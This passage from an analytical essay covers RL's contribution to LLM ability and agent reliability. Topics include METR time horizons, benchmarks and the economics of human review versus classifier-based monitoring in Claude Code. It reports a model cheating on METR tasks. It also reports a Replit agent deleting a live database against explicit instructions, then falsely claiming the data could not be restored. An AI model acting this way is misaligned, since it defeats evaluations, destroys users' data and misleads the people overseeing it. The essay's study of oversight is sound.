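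Gwern has partly come round to this. The essay says that a tool AI can't pull itself up by its bootstraps, and that "You need the right data, not more data." By August 2024, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern was saying that years of watching neural networks grow had suggested that intelligence might be "just a lot of compute applied to a lot of data", in a model with a lot of parameters. That year Gwern also called RL the cherry on the cake. *How did large language models get that way* recounts the source of the image, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of unsupervised learning to the bulk of the cake, supervised learning to the icing and RL to the cherry. The essay now says that RL is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. RL doesn't have to start from scratch if a model has already learned a great deal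 from text, so Barak and Gwern are closer than they first appear.

RL has become a larger part of training since then. In the first reasoning models, it added about 1% to the cost of training. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much computing power as pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that RL gave so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training, which includes RL, is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining had become by early 2023.

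So Barak's 99.9% is out of date, but a training stage's share of computing power doesn't measure how much it contributes to the model's intelligence. A model that writes a 10,000-word solution and learns only whether it passed gets at most one bit from the score. Pretraining on the same amount of text would correct it at every word. RL could therefore use half the computation and still contribute much less than half of what the model knows.

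*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether RL adds new ability. It compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

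A made-up example shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Afterwards, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest maths questions, and for 24 of 25 questions they found at least one sound solution from the original model. They also found that the original models assigned high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions, which suggests that RL was selecting from solutions the original models could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger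 one did extend the range of problems it could solve. This supports Barak, since the small model was imitating static data, but the stronger model, DeepSeek's R1, had itself learned through RL.

Other researchers have since disputed the general conclusion. A group at Nvidia ran RL for much longer, on a wider mix of problems, and found tasks that the trained model could solve but the original could not, however many attempts it got. Another group counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, and on the competition maths they tested, the original model no longer had an advantage when both models got many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends RL with a curriculum, in which trainers control the order of the problems, usually from easy to hard. Starting with easier problems can help because a model that never solves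 a problem never earns a reward to learn from. Gwern makes the same point about a robot arm. Random movements would almost never produce a successful grip, so a dataset of them would teach the arm very little about gripping.

Yue and colleagues may be right about the models they tested, but those models only wrote answers. None searched, ran a program and read the result, or recovered from a failed command. The researchers name the lack of such interaction with an environment as a possible reason why RL added nothing new. Their measure also understates how much RL helps an agent. Having 256 attempts helps if a test suite can pick out the one program that works, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can't discard that attempt and choose a better one.

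The evidence therefore best supports the modest parts of the intelligence claim. Models answer more questions when they can use outside resources, especially after practice using them, and they do better when they can decide how long to think. Learning from their own attempts makes them more reliable, but researchers still disagree about how often it gives them new abilities. Gwern's harsher view of tool AIs has held up less well, because much of what these agents know came from predicting text that people had written.

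## Did unreliable agents keep humans in the loop?

Acting makes a model more capable, but it also gives the model more chances to go wrong. If an agent needs 20 steps for a task, gets each one right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it has a 36% chance of completing the task (0.95^20), assuming the failures are independent. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 separate questions still gets about 19 good answers if it is right 95% of the time, so an error rate that is acceptable in a tool can make an agent fail most of its tasks. Gwern's thesis is that people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, and that exception therefore mattered a lot from 2023 to 2025.

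### How far an agent gets before it fails

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, extended this reasoning to tasks of any length. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a person. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. For any other success rate p, the length is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An agent that succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

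Ord was explaining measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent should succeed 50% or 80% of the time, which it calls the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks difficult enough to take people two hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5.

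| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

The agents did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them only three times shorter.

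Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton (2026) had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and the rate fell for every model. More failures then come early, so agents do better than a constant rate would predict on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Ord also points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. So nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do at the reliability many jobs need.

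The failure rate could appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others. If half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, the agent fails the hard ones early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the overall failure rate falls even if it is constant within every task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a horizon curve alone cannot distinguish this effect from a rate that falls within tasks, and tries to do so with repeated runs of the same task. For five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao rejects the hypothesis that the average failure rate within tasks stays constant or falls, given several assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

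Agents are more reliable on some tasks than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can learn which tasks it always completes can hand those over with few checks, which would be impossible if success were random on every task.

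Errors compound less when an agent can repair them. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps end in lasting failure, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer ones adapted to mistakes much better, while the older ones tended to repeat the failed action. But agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, since they can't repair an error they haven't noticed.

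Agents have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measured time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. It had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In June, its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no robust figure because the model sometimes cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

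In November, METR published a harder set of tasks with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that on these tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Assuming a seven-month doubling time and a constant failure rate, Ord had calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the newer pace, the same calculation gives a lag of less than two years.

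### What agents could do in 2024 and 2025

Customer service needs an agent that succeeds every time. The benchmark tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues built in 2024, measures whether agents do. One model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to exchange a purchase, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules and leave the right entries in its database. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its score fell below 25% when it had to succeed on the same task eight times out of eight. Eight independent attempts at 61% would all succeed only 2% of the time, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's were. That pattern is less useful to a shop than to a programmer, because a shop can't choose what its customers ask for.

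Computer use was further behind. OSWorld, also from 2024, has 369 tasks on real operating systems, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%. The model behind Operator reached 38% in January 2025, roughly half the human rate, and OpenAI was asking customers to let it place orders. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. (That this nearly equals the old human score is a coincidence, since the newer benchmark is a different test.)

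Benchmarks don't measure the effort of working with an agent. Three people at the research company Answer.AI spent a month with Devin and gave it 20 real tasks. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. Their main complaint was that they couldn't predict which tasks would work, because tasks similar to its early successes could fail after days spent on impossible approaches.

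In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of AI's effect on how fast developers work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The developers mostly used an AI code editor and supervised it closely, so the trial is better evidence about the time spent checking AI's work than about agents working unsupervised. It also shows that people may want AI's help even when it slows them down, so adoption alone doesn't prove that AI is useful.

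In a February 2026 follow-up, by contrast, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their refusal made the estimates unreliable, but it is fairly good evidence of demand. Newer models seem to help even more. In a pilot by METR's researchers, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps overall.

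Agents have improved most at completing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professional did. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5. A client who accepted Fable 5.2's work without checking it would still be disappointed more often than not. But a 41% success rate can make it worth running the agent first and having a person judge the result, which was hardly worthwhile at 2.5%.

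### When a check stops paying for itself

A check is worth dropping when it costs more than the errors it would catch. With p for the probability of failure, L for the loss from an uncaught failure and c for the cost of the check, that is when

p × L < c

The dollar amounts in the table are invented for illustration. It assumes a check that costs $10 and an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours, and uses Ord's constant failure rate to convert the permitted failure rate into a task length.

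| Loss from an uncaught failure | Failure rate at which the check breaks even | Longest task worth leaving unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 91 minutes |
| $1,000 | 1% | 9 minutes |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 52 seconds |

The same agent could be "considerably worse" than a tool in one office and clearly worth buying in another, so a single approval rule for a whole company is probably wrong for most of its work.

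Agents caught on first in programming because mistakes in code are relatively easy to catch, fix and undo. Tests catch many failures for a few cents of computing time, and the agent can use the error messages to repair its work before anyone sees it. Version control stores every earlier state of the code, which makes most mistakes easy to undo. A bank transfer or an email to a client has neither protection. So even if models were no more reliable at writing code than at booking travel, they could still have been worth using for code.

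Some losses are large even in programming. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. A failure like this can outweigh the time saved by skipping months of checks, and it is hard to predict from an average success rate. Replit responded mostly by reducing L, separating test databases from live ones and making restoration easier. It also promised a mode in which the agent would only plan and discuss, which would effectively make it a Tool AI.

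### From approving steps to watching

Businesses that deployed agents during the test period gave them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of 20 detailed cases, the developers set the sequence of work in advance. One agent always looked up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, and had freedom only within each stage. The teams limited autonomy to keep the systems reliable. This was sensible because errors compound, so an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through five steps without an error 77% of the time.

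Programmers let agents act without approval more often as they gained experience. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when Claude Code's default settings required approval for each action. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The two findings are consistent, because users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can refuse it. Experienced users were still paying attention, but they had moved from participating in each step to monitoring, in Drexler's terms.

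The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that people were giving the models less freedom than the models could handle. Some of that caution may be rational, because a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% reliability fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours.

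Anthropic then removed step-by-step approval as the default. From August 2026, a classifier (another model) reviewed Claude Code's actions on most individual and team plans and blocked those that looked dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly by arguing that people were bad at reviewing requests. Users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic had a vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the requests that 1,053 paid testers saw. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped it about 5% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

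The formula above greatly overstates the value of a check that misses most failures. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of failures, a $10 check against a $1,000 loss pays only when the agent fails more than 7.4% of the time, compared with 1% if the reviewer catches every failure. So human review can stop being worthwhile even if the agent doesn't improve, and a cheap automatic check can replace it before the agent is safe to run unchecked.

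Anthropic has an interest in fewer interruptions, and its testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have been unusually careless. Its data from real use also favors auto mode, but this is weaker evidence because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they still control what the agent sets out to do, even though they have given up control of individual commands.

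### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. At the end of the year, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* that agents had failed to join the workforce as Altman had suggested they might. He cited ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes on a drop-down menu. The OSWorld and Remote Labor Index scores support both men on general office work in 2025. They were less right about programming, which was hardly a narrow use by the end of the year.

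A later version of the objection accepts that AI is improving fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones, and expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. METR's newer tasks support the claim that there is such a gap. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving here too. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met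 the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) measures the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, because Naam infers the METR-based estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Real requests can also be impossible or badly specified, and if more than a fifth of them are, no agent can reach 80%. Still, such errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

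Gwern's defenders usually reply that low reliability delays adoption without removing the incentive. That reply would be too convenient if the incentive had no visible effects during the delay, but it did. By June 2026, before Anthropic changed the default, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If users approved 97% of permission requests partly out of reflex, as Anthropic thinks, many of them stopped reviewing before they had good evidence that it was safe, whereas Karnofsky had expected the evidence to come first.

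The reply is weaker for open-ended work. A firm can compare p × L with c only if it can roughly estimate all three, and the failure rate of research plans or legal strategies is hard to measure when experts disagree about which ones failed. Checking such work properly may also take as long as doing it. A cautious firm can then take a third option that the formula leaves out and ask the AI for suggestions while its own staff do the work.
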